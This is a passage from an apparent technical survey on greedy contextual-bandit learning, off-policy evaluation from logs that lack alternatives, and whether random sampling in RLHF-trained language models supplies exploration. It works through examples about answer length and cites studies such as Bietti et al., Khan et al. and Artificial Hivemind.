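Kannan and colleagues generalize this with smoothed analysis, a method that Spielman and Teng developed to study algorithms whose worst cases are rare. In each round, an adversary who has seen the whole history chooses a feature vector for every option. Random noise with standard deviation σ then shifts each feature slightly. The learner sees rewards only for the options it picks, and picking could in principle filter out the useful variation, but the proof shows that enough survives in every direction. After T rounds with d features, regret is at most of order

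√(Td) / σ²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner needs no initial data.

Divided by the number of rounds, this bound shrinks to zero, but it can take a long time to become informative. With ten features, σ = 0.1 and a hidden constant of 1, the bound is about 316,000 after a million rounds, or 0.32 per round, when rewards are of order 1. After 100 million rounds, it is about 0.03 per round.

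If each option has its own weights, as in the sentence example, noise alone is not enough, and the learner also needs some initial data on every option. The amount depends on σ and the size of the weights but not on the number of rounds. Kannan and colleagues give simple examples in which a learner without enough of this data has a constant probability of linear regret.

When noise provides enough variety, deliberate exploration gains little. For shared weights drawn from a known distribution, *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) proves that a greedy learner that updates in small batches comes within logarithmic factors of the lowest average regret any algorithm could achieve on the same problem. The greedy learner's data are rich enough to simulate a run of any other algorithm over fewer rounds, so it always has at least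 as much information as that algorithm had somewhat earlier. The result holds even if the same option is best in every round.

### How much depends on the formula

Slivkins and colleagues also extend their theory of decoys to varied contexts, where a decoy must correctly predict the reactions to an inferior policy in every context. Whether decoys exist depends on the contexts and the formula.

With linear rewards, shared weights and diverse contexts, no policy leaves the weights unidentifiable. Contexts are diverse enough if the features of different options vary independently and each option's possible feature vectors span the whole space. Suppose the feature vectors of the options a policy has chosen so far don't span the space. Then in some context every option's vector lies outside their span, so whatever the policy picks there adds a new direction. Repeating this gives enough equations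 to determine all the weights, as in the example about tone.

Decoys can reappear when the contexts are low-dimensional. Suppose an assistant can give various kinds of answer or ask a clarifying question. Answers score strictly between −1 and 1, depending on their features, and the value of asking is a separate weight that doesn't affect those scores. Suppose also that this weight is 1, so asking is always best, but the assistant believes it is −1 and so never asks. Its predictions about answers are still correct, so users' reactions to answers can't correct its belief about asking, however varied the requests are.

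The greedy learner does worst when the only assumption is that rewards are smooth, meaning that similar options in similar contexts have similar rewards. Slivkins and colleagues prove that decoys then exist for almost all reward functions. In the sentence example, the assumption might be that one more sentence from the user changes satisfaction by at most ten points. Brief answers satisfy 75% of people who write three sentences, so they could satisfy anywhere from 55% to 95% of those who write five. Long answers satisfy 75% of the five-sentence group, so either length could be better for them. The assumption that satisfaction follows a straight line settled the question only because it is much stronger than smoothness.

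### Greedy and exploring learners compared

Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, tested greedy choice on more than 500 datasets, including medical, text and sensor data. They turned each labelled dataset into a bandit problem by treating the labels as options and revealing only whether the chosen label was correct. The table shows, for each rival, the number of datasets on which the greedy learner did significantly better minus the number on which it did significantly worse.

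| Rival | How it explores | Same settings for all datasets (330) | Best settings for each dataset (530) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | Favours options that could plausibly be best | −7 | −30 |
| Cover-NU | Randomizes among policies trained to differ | +10 | −93 |
| Greedy bagging | Randomizes among policies fitted to resampled data | +50 | −22 |
| ε-greedy | Picks any option at random with a small probability | +54 | +58 |

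When Bietti and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset, the greedy learner came a close second to RegCB. When they chose the best settings for each dataset, it did worse than every other algorithm except ε-greedy, possibly because it has fewer settings to adjust. It also did worse when they scored correct and incorrect choices as losses of 0 and 1 instead of −1 and 0. On some datasets it failed to find a good policy that Cover-NU found.

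These tests favour a greedy learner because the relationship between contexts and correct labels never changes. They also measure only how well each algorithm chooses. Bietti and colleagues warn that logs from the greedy learner and RegCB are unsuitable for evaluating other policies later, because both algorithms choose deterministically. A greedy assistant could therefore serve its users well and still leave a log that violates positivity.

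In *RIE-Greedy*, Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues (2026) built a simulation from about 200,000 marketing emails, with 113 features of each customer and 50 possible offers. All the algorithms they compared performed about equally well, which they attribute to the variety of customers. In a simpler version with only two customer features, a purely greedy learner did poorly. But every simulation began with 1,000 offers chosen at random, so even the greedy learner started with experimental data. Li and colleagues caution that it is hard to verify whether contexts are diverse enough, and that accidental exploration may fail when preferences drift.

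Variation can also come from the system itself. In Li and colleagues' simulations, training split the data at random, so the fitted model, and hence the choice of offer, varied between updates. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that the randomness of a reference model can have a similar effect under a strong KL penalty.

### Varied requests and unusual users

Greedy learning is more promising than the single-context examples suggested, because requests to an assistant differ in topic, length, language and purpose. The assistant sees its users' circumstances only through what they write, but greedy learning may still work. Park and Shirani Faradonbeh (2022), in *Worst-case Performance of Greedy Policies in Bandits with Imperfect Context Observations*, prove that a greedy learner's regret still grows slowly when the learner observes a noisy, transformed version of each context.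 They assume bell-shaped contexts and shared linear weights, and they measure regret against a policy with the same imperfect information.

A greater difficulty is that the assistant predicts how people would react to an option from the reactions of others who received it. Suppose lawyers paste in long contract passages, so the assistant always gives them long answers, but most of them want a one-line verdict. Brief answers would satisfy 95% of them, but the line fitted to fact-seekers predicts only 55% satisfaction with brief answers for a seven-sentence request. If lawyers are 2% of the people who write seven sentences and long answers satisfy only 30% of them, satisfaction in that group falls from 85% to about 84%, which is easy to overlook.

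Recording users' professions would show that lawyers dislike long answers, but not that they would like brief ones. The formula for brief answers would gain a new weight for lawyers, but the log has no data for estimating it because no lawyer has ever received a brief answer. More detailed profiles therefore help only if people with each recorded trait sometimes get each kind of answer. In simulations by Bastani and colleagues, adding features improved the greedy learner's performance, but those features varied independently, whereas being a lawyer is correlated with writing long requests.

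The guarantees also give rare users little protection. The regret bound that Slivkins and colleagues prove for varied contexts is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest context, so a request type that arrives once in a million times makes the bound at least a million times larger than the logarithm of time alone would suggest. Because regret is summed over all users, an algorithm can also keep it low for a long time while serving a small group badly.

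Bastani and colleagues found an example of this in patient records for warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies between patients. A high dose was best for a very small number of them. The greedy learner never chose it, yet had the lowest regret of all the algorithms over the available patients, because the others made more mistakes while learning who needed the high dose. Greedy-First detected the lack of data, switched to experiments and ended up with higher regret. With more patients, the exploring algorithms would eventually have achieved lower regret than the greedy one. The comparison also counted every wrong dose equally, regardless of how much it would harm the patient.

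## What can be inferred from logs that lack alternatives

An analyst who has only a finished log can't try other options, so they have to make an assumption about how users would have reacted to those options. A weak assumption leaves a wide range of possible values for the missing reactions, and stronger assumptions narrow that range, sometimes to a single number. The log may contradict an assumption, but the analyst can't use it to confirm what the assumption implies about options the system never tried.

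### Bounds that assume almost nothing

The mildest assumption is that a satisfaction rate lies between 0% and 100%. Manski used this kind of assumption in 1990 to bound the effects of treatments. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), a post on an econometrics blog, explains that if everyone received a treatment, the average result would be a weighted sum of two averages. The average for people who did receive it can be estimated from the data, but the average that everyone else would have had is unknown. The analyst gets the bounds by replacing the unknown average with its lowest and highest possible values.

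In the running example, the always-brief policy has a value of 0.4 + 0.5q, where q is the unknown share of advice-seekers whom a brief answer would satisfy. Since q can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the value lies in the interval from 0.4 to 0.9 found earlier. The interval's width is the share of the policy's choices that the log doesn't support, multiplied by the range of the reward. For the policy that swaps the two lengths, the interval runs from 0 to 1.

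The assistant's own value of 0.8 lies inside the interval for the always-brief policy, so the bounds don't show which of the two is better. Firmer conclusions are possible when fewer requests lack an alternative. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) combines an ordinary estimate for the people with overlap with worst-case bounds for everyone else. Suppose an assistant varies the length of 90% of its answers at random, and the satisfaction rate among these is 10 points lower for brief answers than for long ones. It always answers the remaining 10% of requests at length, which satisfies 80% of those users. For them, switching to brief answers could change satisfaction by between −80 and +20 points. Over all requests, the change must then lie between −17 and −7 points, so long answers are better on average whatever the missing reactions would have been. If the assistant always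 answered 40% of requests at length, the interval would run from −38 to +2 points, which includes zero, so the bounds would not show which length is better.

A log can determine the exact difference between two policies' values even when it determines neither value. Suppose the original assistant had also given long answers to a few randomly chosen factual questions, and these satisfied 70% of people. The value of the always-brief policy could still be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.90, and the value of the policy that swaps the lengths anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85. But both policies answer personal questions briefly, so q cancels when we subtract one value from the other, and the always-brief policy is better by exactly 0.05. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) proves a general condition for AI systems that choose among tools. If only the range of rewards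 is known, the log determines the difference only when the two policies make the same choices wherever the log lacks support.

*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of interval-producing methods across the sciences, argues that an interval is the correct answer when support is missing. Some analysts instead see an interval as a sign that their method is too weak.

### Limiting how fast satisfaction can change

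Assuming that similar requests produce similar reactions is not enough to narrow the interval, as Manski (1992) explains in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*. Continuity means that satisfaction hardly changes between requests that are near enough to each other, but it doesn't determine how near they must be, so any satisfaction rate is possible at a fixed distance from the data.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, supply the missing number. They assume that the average reward of an option changes by at most L per unit of distance between contexts. If the log never contains option a in context x, its average reward there must lie between

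max(0, maxⱼ [m̂(xⱼ, a) − L × d(x, xⱼ)]) and min(1, minⱼ [m̂(xⱼ, a) + L × d(x, xⱼ)]),

where the xⱼ are the contexts in which the log does contain the option, m̂ is its estimated average reward and d is the distance. Each observed context thus sets a limit that loosens with distance, and the tightest limit applies. Khan and colleagues prove that no narrower interval follows from these assumptions, even with unlimited data.

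The users in the previous section wrote requests of one to seven sentences. Brief answers satisfied 85% of those who wrote one sentence, 80% of those who wrote two and 75% of those who wrote three. No one who wrote five or more sentences received a brief answer. The table shows how the conclusions depend on the limit on how much satisfaction can change with each added sentence.

| Largest change per sentence | Brief answers, 5 sentences | 6 sentences | 7 sentences | Value of always-brief policy |
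|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 65–85% | 60–90% | 55–95% | 0.70–0.85 |
| 10 points | 55–95% | 45–100% | 35–100% | 0.63–0.89 |
| 20 points | 35–100% | 15–100% | 0–100% | 0.48–0.90 |
| No limit | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0–100% | 0.40–0.90 |

The log rules out any limit below five points, because satisfaction falls that fast among the shorter requests. It can't rule out a higher limit, because satisfaction may change faster where the log has no data. Manski similarly notes that a statistical test can detect a fitted model's failures only where there are data.

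Khan and colleagues therefore suggest starting from the result a policy must achieve and working out how smooth reactions would have to be to guarantee it, rather than choosing L in advance. A developer who wants the always-brief policy to satisfy at least 60% of users would need each added sentence to change satisfaction by no more than 11.7 points. The developer might use older products or experience to judge whether people's reactions are plausibly that smooth.

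Khan and colleagues also consider the assumption that reactions only rise or only fall as some feature increases. This can be more useful than an assumption about how quickly reactions change. If brief answers never become more popular as requests get longer, they satisfy at most 75% of people who write five or more sentences. The always-brief policy is then worth at most 0.775, which is less than the current assistant's 0.8. None of the limits in the table is enough to show this. But the assumption could be wrong if, for example, many of the longest requests came from lawyers who wanted a one-line verdict.

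To test their bounds, Khan and colleagues used a log from Yahoo's front page, which had shown news articles chosen at random. They discarded rows to imitate a cautious system that showed certain users only the more promising articles, then evaluated policies that restricted fewer users. Between 4% and 17% of the data points had no overlap. With L = 1, the intervals were 74% to 92% narrower than those based only on the range of the reward. Using a fitted model's predictions without bounds overestimated the policies' value. The intervals were probably narrower partly because people rarely clicked, since the range alone allows a click rate as high as 100% where there was no overlap.

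In a second test, on a yeast dataset, logs of 10,000 rows were almost always inconsistent with L = 1 and L = 2. With L = 3, the intervals contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 97% of runs.

These bounds require a meaningful distance between contexts. If the log records only whether a request is a quick fact or a personal decision, there is no natural distance between the two. If it records many features, most requests are far apart, so the bounds are loose. Estimating the bounds also takes more data as features are added. With five features, halving the typical error can take 128 times as many rows, compared with four times for bounds based only on the range.

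### Learning a new policy despite the gaps

A developer training a new policy has to decide how to treat options the log doesn't support. Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies.

The simplest remedy is to forbid options that the old policy never chose. The developer sets their probability under the new policy to zero and rescales the rest, which makes inverse propensity weighting unbiased again. But the new policy can then never choose a better option that the old one ignored, and in the running example it has no choices left. The remedy also takes a lot of computation, because the new system must compute the old policy's probabilities for every request it serves and, after several rounds of training, those of every earlier policy.

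Another remedy is to fill in the missing rewards. Using the lowest possible reward gives the bottom of the interval, 0.4 for the always-brief policy, and steers training away from options the log doesn't cover. Using a fitted model's predictions gives a single estimate, whose bias is the model's average error on those options, weighted by how often the new policy would choose them. Doubly robust estimators start from a model's predictions and correct them using the model's weighted errors on the logged data. Where the log has no data, they can't make that correction and depend on the model alone.

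The remaining remedy allows unsupported options but limits their total share of the new policy's choices to κ. With κ = 10%, the new assistant could give brief answers to one in five personal questions, and its value would be uncertain by at most 0.1. The developer can estimate the share from the shortfall in the average weight, as described earlier. In practice, Sachdeva and colleagues enforce the limit by adding a constant to every logged reward. Weighting counts unsupported options as zero, so a larger constant lowers their estimated value relative to supported options.

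Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies on photographs and credit-card data converted into logs. They removed every option to which the logging policy gave a probability below 1%. Forbidding unsupported options performed poorly, probably because it removed some of the best ones. Limiting the share of unsupported options and doubly robust estimation both did well on both datasets. When the researchers hid some features from the reward model, every method that used its predictions got worse, but the results of limiting the share did not change. On the photographs, the accuracy of limiting the share fell only from 88% to 85% as the proportion of unsupported options rose from 43% to 81%. The researchers recommend this method for practical use.

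The tests favor a method that stays close to the old policy, because the logging policies were trained networks and most of the labels they almost never chose were presumably wrong. But an assistant may have avoided an option only because of an early mistake. In world B, where reversing the lengths would satisfy everyone, a limit of 10% would allow an improvement of at most 2 percentage points out of a possible 20.

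### When an update works as an experiment

When a log covers several versions of a system, the earlier result from Langford and colleagues lets an analyst evaluate policies that combine them. Suppose one version answered everything briefly and satisfied 80% of fact-seekers and 60% of advice-seekers, while the next answered everything at length and satisfied 70% and 80%. If the two groups are the same size, the versions have values of 0.70 and 0.75. A policy that answers factual questions briefly and personal ones at length has a value of 0.80. The analyst can establish this from the log even though neither version followed that policy.

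Many logs don't record propensities. Strehl and colleagues estimate them by counting how often each option appeared in each context over the whole period. They tried this on about a month of advertising data, with 880,000 advertisements and 19 million events for testing. They estimated that a policy trained this way, and limited to advertisements that had already appeared on the same page, would get clicks 1.32% of the time, compared with 1.11% for choosing at random among the same advertisements. A policy that chose the advertisement with the highest predicted click rate had an estimated click rate of zero. They checked whether this policy's choices were good advertisements that the old system had missed, but the choices were implausible.

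A change in the requests can be mistaken for an effect of the answers. Suppose an assistant switched from brief to long answers to personal questions, and satisfaction rose from 60% to 80%. The switch may have had no effect. If, whatever the length of the answer, 90% of people with minor decisions are satisfied and 50% of people with major ones are, then satisfaction would have risen just as much if the share of minor decisions had grown from a quarter to three quarters. An analyst can correct for this if the log records which decisions were minor.

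The users may also change. People who dislike brief answers may leave before the update, and those who stay may learn which questions the assistant handles well. Requests that both versions treat alike provide a partial check. If factual questions got the same brief answers before and after the update and satisfaction with them also rose, something other than answer length probably caused the increase.

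Changes in the available options cause a different error. In an example from Strehl and colleagues, a system shows one advertisement on the first day, until its budget runs out, and another on the second. Counting over both days gives each an estimated propensity of one half. An analyst who uses these estimates to test policies on the second day's data would estimate the existing system's value at twice the correct figure, because the second advertisement's true propensity that day was 1. A policy that always chose the first advertisement would score zero, even if that advertisement was better.

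If a developer releases an update because satisfaction has just dipped, some of the recovery that follows may be chance. An update is therefore a good natural experiment only if its timing didn't depend on requests or reactions, and if the mix of users and requests stayed the same or the log records how it changed. Even then, the comparison is between whole versions. If the new model gives longer answers but is also more accurate and more cheerful, the log can't show how much of the improvement came from length.

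When a system's choices did not vary over time, an analyst can use differences between places instead. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) addresses logs in which the system always made the same choice, and also options that are new. Tanaka and colleagues describe its approach as borrowing data from other domains, such as other countries or hospitals. The analyst then has to assume that part of what determines people's reactions is the same in both places.

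### Requests near a threshold

A single fixed policy may also treat nearly identical requests differently. Suppose an assistant scores requests from 0 to 100 for how personal they seem and gives long answers to those above 50. Requests that score 49 and 51 are almost the same but get answers of different lengths, so comparing users' reactions to those answers shows the effect of length on borderline requests. Social scientists call this a regression discontinuity design.

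*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to systems with many features and options. It replaces the propensity with an approximate propensity, the average probability of an option over a small neighbourhood of the context. This average is still 0 or 1 far from the threshold, but at the threshold it is one half for each length. If average reactions change continuously there, the difference β between the two options is identifiable at the threshold.

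To evaluate policies that differ elsewhere, Narita and colleagues assume that β is the same in every context. With two lengths, the value of a new policy is then

V(π) = V(π₀) + β × (share of brief answers under π − share under π₀),

where β is the advantage of brief answers over long ones.

This assumption is especially doubtful for an assistant that chooses well. Such an assistant switches where two options are equally good, so there is no difference at its threshold, however large the difference is for other users. In the example with requests of different lengths, the lines for brief and long answers cross at four sentences, where each satisfies 70%. A greedy assistant with accurate estimates would switch there, and if a few users wrote requests of about that length, the analyst would find that β is zero. The formula would then give the always-brief policy a value of 0.80, although the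 two lines imply 0.70.

In a simulation with a deterministic logging policy, Narita and colleagues' estimates had a typical error of 0.06, compared with 0.34 for a linear model that misrepresented the effects of the users' features. The test was favourable to their method because the simulated rewards satisfied the constant-difference assumption.

Narita and colleagues also studied Mercari, an online marketplace that offered coupons to the 80% of eligible new customers for whom its model predicted the largest effect. Near the threshold, selection raised spending by 35% to 92% of the average, depending on how wide a band of customers they included. The narrowest band gave the 35% estimate, with a standard error of 59 points, while the widest gave 72%, with a standard error of 21. Selected customers still spent less overall than the others, apparently because the model had selected people who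 were unlikely to buy anything, so simply comparing the two groups could misleadingly suggest that the coupons reduced spending. Without the constant-difference assumption, the estimates near the threshold support offering coupons to slightly more customers, but provide little information about customers far from it.

A tool that withholds code suggestions below a confidence threshold allows a similar comparison. Its developer would need an outcome that can be measured whether or not a suggestion appears, such as how long the programmer takes to finish the function.

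### Variation in what users do

Tanaka and colleagues use randomness in users' behaviour instead of the system's. A shopping site may show the same ranked list to everyone in a given context, but some people click the top item and others scroll down. The reward, such as a purchase, comes only after a click. Their estimator weights each reward by how much more or less often people would click the item under the new policy:

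V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ [p(xᵢ, a, π) / p(xᵢ, a, π₀)] × Cᵢ(a) × Rᵢ(a).

Here p(x, a, π) is the probability that a user in context x clicks item a under policy π, Cᵢ(a) is 1 if user i clicked item a, and Rᵢ(a) is the reward that followed. In the example, the logging policy always shows three items in the same order.

| Item | Chance of a click, logged order | Chance of a click, new policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
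| 1 | 80% | 55% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 50% | 39% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 20% | 48% | 2.40 |

The estimate is unbiased if every item that people might click under the new policy has some chance of a click under the old one, and if what people do after clicking does not depend on the other items or their order. The formula also needs the click probabilities. For an order that the site never showed, these have to come from a model of how position affects clicks, so the method still extrapolates. This extrapolation may be easier than the one it replaces, since people tend to click higher items more often on many kinds of page.

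In simulations with completely fixed rankings, this estimator had lower error than three standard weighting methods, even when Tanaka and colleagues estimated the click probabilities from the log. Its error rose only slightly when other items influenced what people did after clicking. In tests based on data from a video app, the old and new policies were both deterministic, and each showed six of ten videos. Some videos on the new list had therefore never appeared on the old one, and a noticeable bias remained.

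This method could work for an assistant that offers several suggestions or links, but not for one that gives a single answer, because users can't click an answer they weren't shown.

### Learning to translate from a fixed log

In an early test with language, Lawrence and colleagues took machine translation systems trained on general text and adapted them to transcribed talks and to news, using logs that contained only each system's most probable translation. They simulated users' ratings with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

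Lawrence and colleagues show that the obvious training objective fails. It multiplies each logged translation's rating by the new system's probability of producing it, then averages the results. Ratings are never negative, so raising the probability of a bad logged translation still improves the score, and the new system scores best by copying the old one. Dividing by the total probability of the logged translations removes this incentive, but the new system can then get the maximum score by keeping a single top-rated translation and dropping every lower-rated one, including very good ones. It may shift their probability to worse translations that aren't in the log.

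They solved this by training a model to predict ratings and applying it to all the candidate translations, the same remedy as filling in missing rewards.

| Training method | Talks, gain over 22.76 | News, gain over 25.27 |
|---|---|---|
| Logged ratings, divided by total probability | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| With predicted ratings for other translations | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| With a tuned weight on the predictions | +2.02 | +1.13 |
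| Training on human translations | +2.82 | +2.81 |

For the talks, the best method recovered about 70% of the improvement that human translations made possible. Learning from a log of randomly sampled translations worked hardly better, with a gain of 2.09. These gains are real improvements on new sentences, because Lawrence and colleagues scored the results against human translations instead of estimating them from the log.

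This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the systems had only 12 to 14 features and used the same weights for every sentence, so a rating of one translation was informative about many others. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the variety of sentences served as exploration, much as varied requests can for a greedy learner. The simulated ratings were also more consistent than real users' ratings, since real users may disagree about what makes a good translation.

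Using a log to evaluate a new system proved harder than using it to improve one. Lawrence and colleagues used 10,000 randomly sampled translations to estimate the score of the system trained on human translations. Their average estimates were wrong by one to eight points, depending on the method and the type of text, and in most cases the error was larger than any improvement in the table.

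## Whether random sampling in language models supplies the missing alternatives

A language model draws each answer at random, so an assistant built on one may answer similar requests differently even if no one planned an experiment. The assistant in the running example always answered personal questions at length. A real model might write long answers 90% of the time and brief ones 10% of the time, and users' reactions to the brief ones would start to fill the empty cell. How much this helps depends on how often the alternatives appear after training and whether they differ in ways that matter to people.

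### How training reweights the reference model

Once developers have fitted a reward model r(x, a) to people's choices, they adjust the language model to earn a high reward under the KL penalty described earlier. For each request x, the trained policy π maximizes

Σₐ π(a | x) r(x, a) − (1/η) Σₐ π(a | x) ln[π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)],

where π_ref is the reference model. The second sum is the KL divergence between the two policies, and η sets how strongly rewards can reweight the answers. A small η means a heavy penalty. The solution is

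π\*(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) e^(η r(x, a)) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σₐ π_ref(a | x) e^(η r(x, a)).

To check this, take logarithms of the solution, solve for r(x, a) and substitute the result into the objective. The terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves

(1/η) ln Z(x) − (1/η) Σₐ π(a | x) ln[π(a | x) / π\*(a | x)].

Only the last sum depends on π. It is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so π\* is the best policy.

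Suppose every reward lies between −B and B. Then e^(ηr) lies between e^(−ηB) and e^(ηB), and so does Z(x), which is an average of such terms. Each answer's probability therefore stays within a factor of e^(2ηB) of its probability under the reference model, so a reward model that badly underrates an answer can make it rare but can't reduce its probability to zero.

The table applies this to personal questions. The reference model answers them briefly 10% of the time, and B is 1. At first the reward model wrongly gives brief answers a reward of −1 and long ones 1. Later it learns the opposite.

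| η | Chance of a brief answer before the correction | Personal questions needed for 100 brief answers | Chance of a brief answer after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 6,750 | 45% |
| 3 | 0.028% | 363,000 | 98% |
| 5 | 0.0005% | 20 million | over 99.9% |

With η = 1, the assistant soon collects enough reactions to reveal the mistake, but even then it gives most people the long answers they like less. Raising η to 5 would make it act fully on that evidence, but it would need 20 million personal questions to collect 100 reactions to brief answers. When ηB is 5, the guaranteed minimum probability is about 1/22,000 of the original.

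### Greedy training that still samples

Two recent theoretical results suggest that this leftover randomness can replace planned exploration. Both concern "greedy" training, in which the learner applies its current reward estimates without adding a bonus for uncertain answers. The learner still samples its answers at random from the reweighted policy rather than always choosing the top-rated one.

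Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, study a learner that shows people two answers in each round, records which one they prefer and refits its estimates. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which narrows the factor to e^η, and that the true reward function is one of N candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, regret after T rounds is at most of order

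e^η × d × ln(NT/δ),

where d measures the complexity of the set of candidates. They also prove a version for preferences that no single scale can represent, such as those that run in a circle.

Regret grows this slowly because, under the penalty, an error in the estimated rewards adds regret roughly proportional to the square of the error. After t rounds, the squared error is roughly proportional to 1/t, so its sum over all rounds grows logarithmically. This argument requires the comparisons to keep covering every answer that matters, which the bounded factor guarantees.

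Regret here is measured against the best policy under the same penalty, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. In the row for η = 1, an assistant that gives the better answer only 45% of the time has no regret. The learner's data are also more varied than a deployed assistant's would be, because one answer in each pair comes from the current policy and the other from the reference model. To match this, an assistant would have to take half its answers from the model as it was before preference training. In simulations with six options and η = 1, Wu and colleagues found that greedy training had only slightly more regret than methods that add a bonus for uncertainty.

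Kang's result, mentioned earlier, puts a fixed limit on the total reward lost by using the reward model's top-ranked answer. All the answers in a comparison come from the current policy, so the result doesn't depend on a separate supply from the reference model. It requires that the candidate reward functions include the true one, that the learner finds the best-fitting candidate exactly, and that the best answer beats every other possible answer by at least a fixed margin. The last condition is hard to meet in language, since a good answer usually has a paraphrase that is just as good.

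The fixed limit can also be very large. For comparisons of two answers, its formula contains the factor e^(8ηB), which is about 3,000 when ηB is 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ when ηB is 5. The factor reflects how rare some answers may become during training. It does not appear in a companion result for a learner that collects all its comparisons from the reference model. That learner's expected regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

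In Kang's simulations, greedy training with η set to 1, 2 or 3 nearly always identified the best of six options well before round 100. But the reference model gave each option one time in six, and Kang had searched for a problem in which the best option was clearly ahead. The simulations therefore don't show how long a learner would take to discover a good answer that the reference model rarely gives.

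### Answers too rare to appear

The trained policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. A language model gives every answer some probability, because the formula that turns its scores into token probabilities never produces an exact zero. But in practice, many answers are too rare to matter. If the reference model gives an answer once in a trillion times and ηB is 5, training can raise its frequency to at most about once in 45 million.

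Training that makes models helpful and safe seems to leave them with fewer choices. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that such training typically divides the branching factor, the effective number of tokens a model chooses among at each step, by two to five. The paper also reports that the branching factor can fall from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer, which is equivalent to choosing between two tokens with probabilities of about 95% and 5%. The start matters because it can commit the model to a kind of answer, such as a refusal, a question or a list. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) uses the same measure to compare Llama-2 and Llama-3 models before and after this training.

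Sampling settings can then remove the remaining variation. Lowering the temperature to τ raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the first token determines whether an answer to a personal question will be brief, and the token that leads to a brief answer has a probability of 10%.

| Setting | Chance of a brief answer |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 10% |
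| Temperature 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Temperature 0.2 | 0.002% |
| Temperature 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.9 | 0 |

With the cut-off, the other token alone makes up the full 90%. The last two rows violate positivity outright, and the guaranteed minimum no longer applies because it describes the model's full distribution, not the trimmed one that users see.

A developer can use different settings for serving users and for learning from them. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) do this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which reports experiments at Google DeepMind. They judge each model by the answers it gives when it always picks the most likely token. To collect feedback, they sample from the five most likely tokens, because a choice between two different answers is more informative. Their training also penalizes departures from a moving average of recent versions instead of a fixed reference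 model, so the minimum derived above doesn't apply.

### Different wording, same substance

Two sampled answers can have almost no sentences in common and still give the same advice. Users' reactions to them then provide evidence about wording, but not about the alternatives a developer cares about.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 models, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They scored the similarity of every pair of answers with a model that represents texts as vectors. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82.

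Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the sameness. They found a similar average, 0.805, in 15 newer models. But pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, so a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief can count as near-duplicates. Some convergence remained after allowing for this, since Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

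Counting ideas shows more clearly what a log would contain. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked the 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. A sculptor appeared in 18% and a weaver in 14%, and 23 other comparisons appeared in fewer than seven answers each. Many of the rare ones came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. Among the answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% used a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. Across all the topics, the most common idea accounted for an average of 48% of the answers they could classify.

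Schaeffer and colleagues note that nobody has measured how varied people's own answers to these requests would be. This missing measurement matters for claims about human creativity, but less for a developer reading a log, who needs to know only how often each alternative appears. The evidence here suggests that the alternatives exist but are unevenly spread. Pooling 15 models probably overstates the variety that users of any one assistant see, and the top-p cut-off in both studies may have removed some rare ideas.

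In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study at Meta, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers written to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country. For example, one person struggling with a loss may want an answer that draws on their faith, while another may want a secular one. But 21 language models answering in English leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression.

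The team then checked whether sampling would produce the missing kinds of answer. Among sets of four answers drawn at a temperature of 1, only 15% on average contained one that reflected traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasized economic and physical security. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 or 1 didn't consistently help, because choosing words more randomly doesn't necessarily change the values an answer expresses. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these averages to 60% and 53%.

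This difference carried over to training. Zhang and colleagues simulated raters who always preferred one kind of value and trained Llama models on their choices. With independently sampled answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals on that value about as often as expected by chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied answers from one model, the fine-tuned models won about 70–90% of the time. The models could already write the missing answers, so the failure came from the sampling method.

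### When users see one answer

Wu and colleagues assume that people compare at least two answers, as does Kang, but most chats show one at a time. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that proves logarithmic regret for learners that observe rewards directly. Such rewards are closer to a satisfaction rating, but those learners add a bonus for uncertainty.

Users' reactions to single, randomly sampled answers are still useful. The sampling depends on the user only through the request and the history, so unconfoundedness holds. The developer can also calculate the propensities from the model if the log records the sampling settings.

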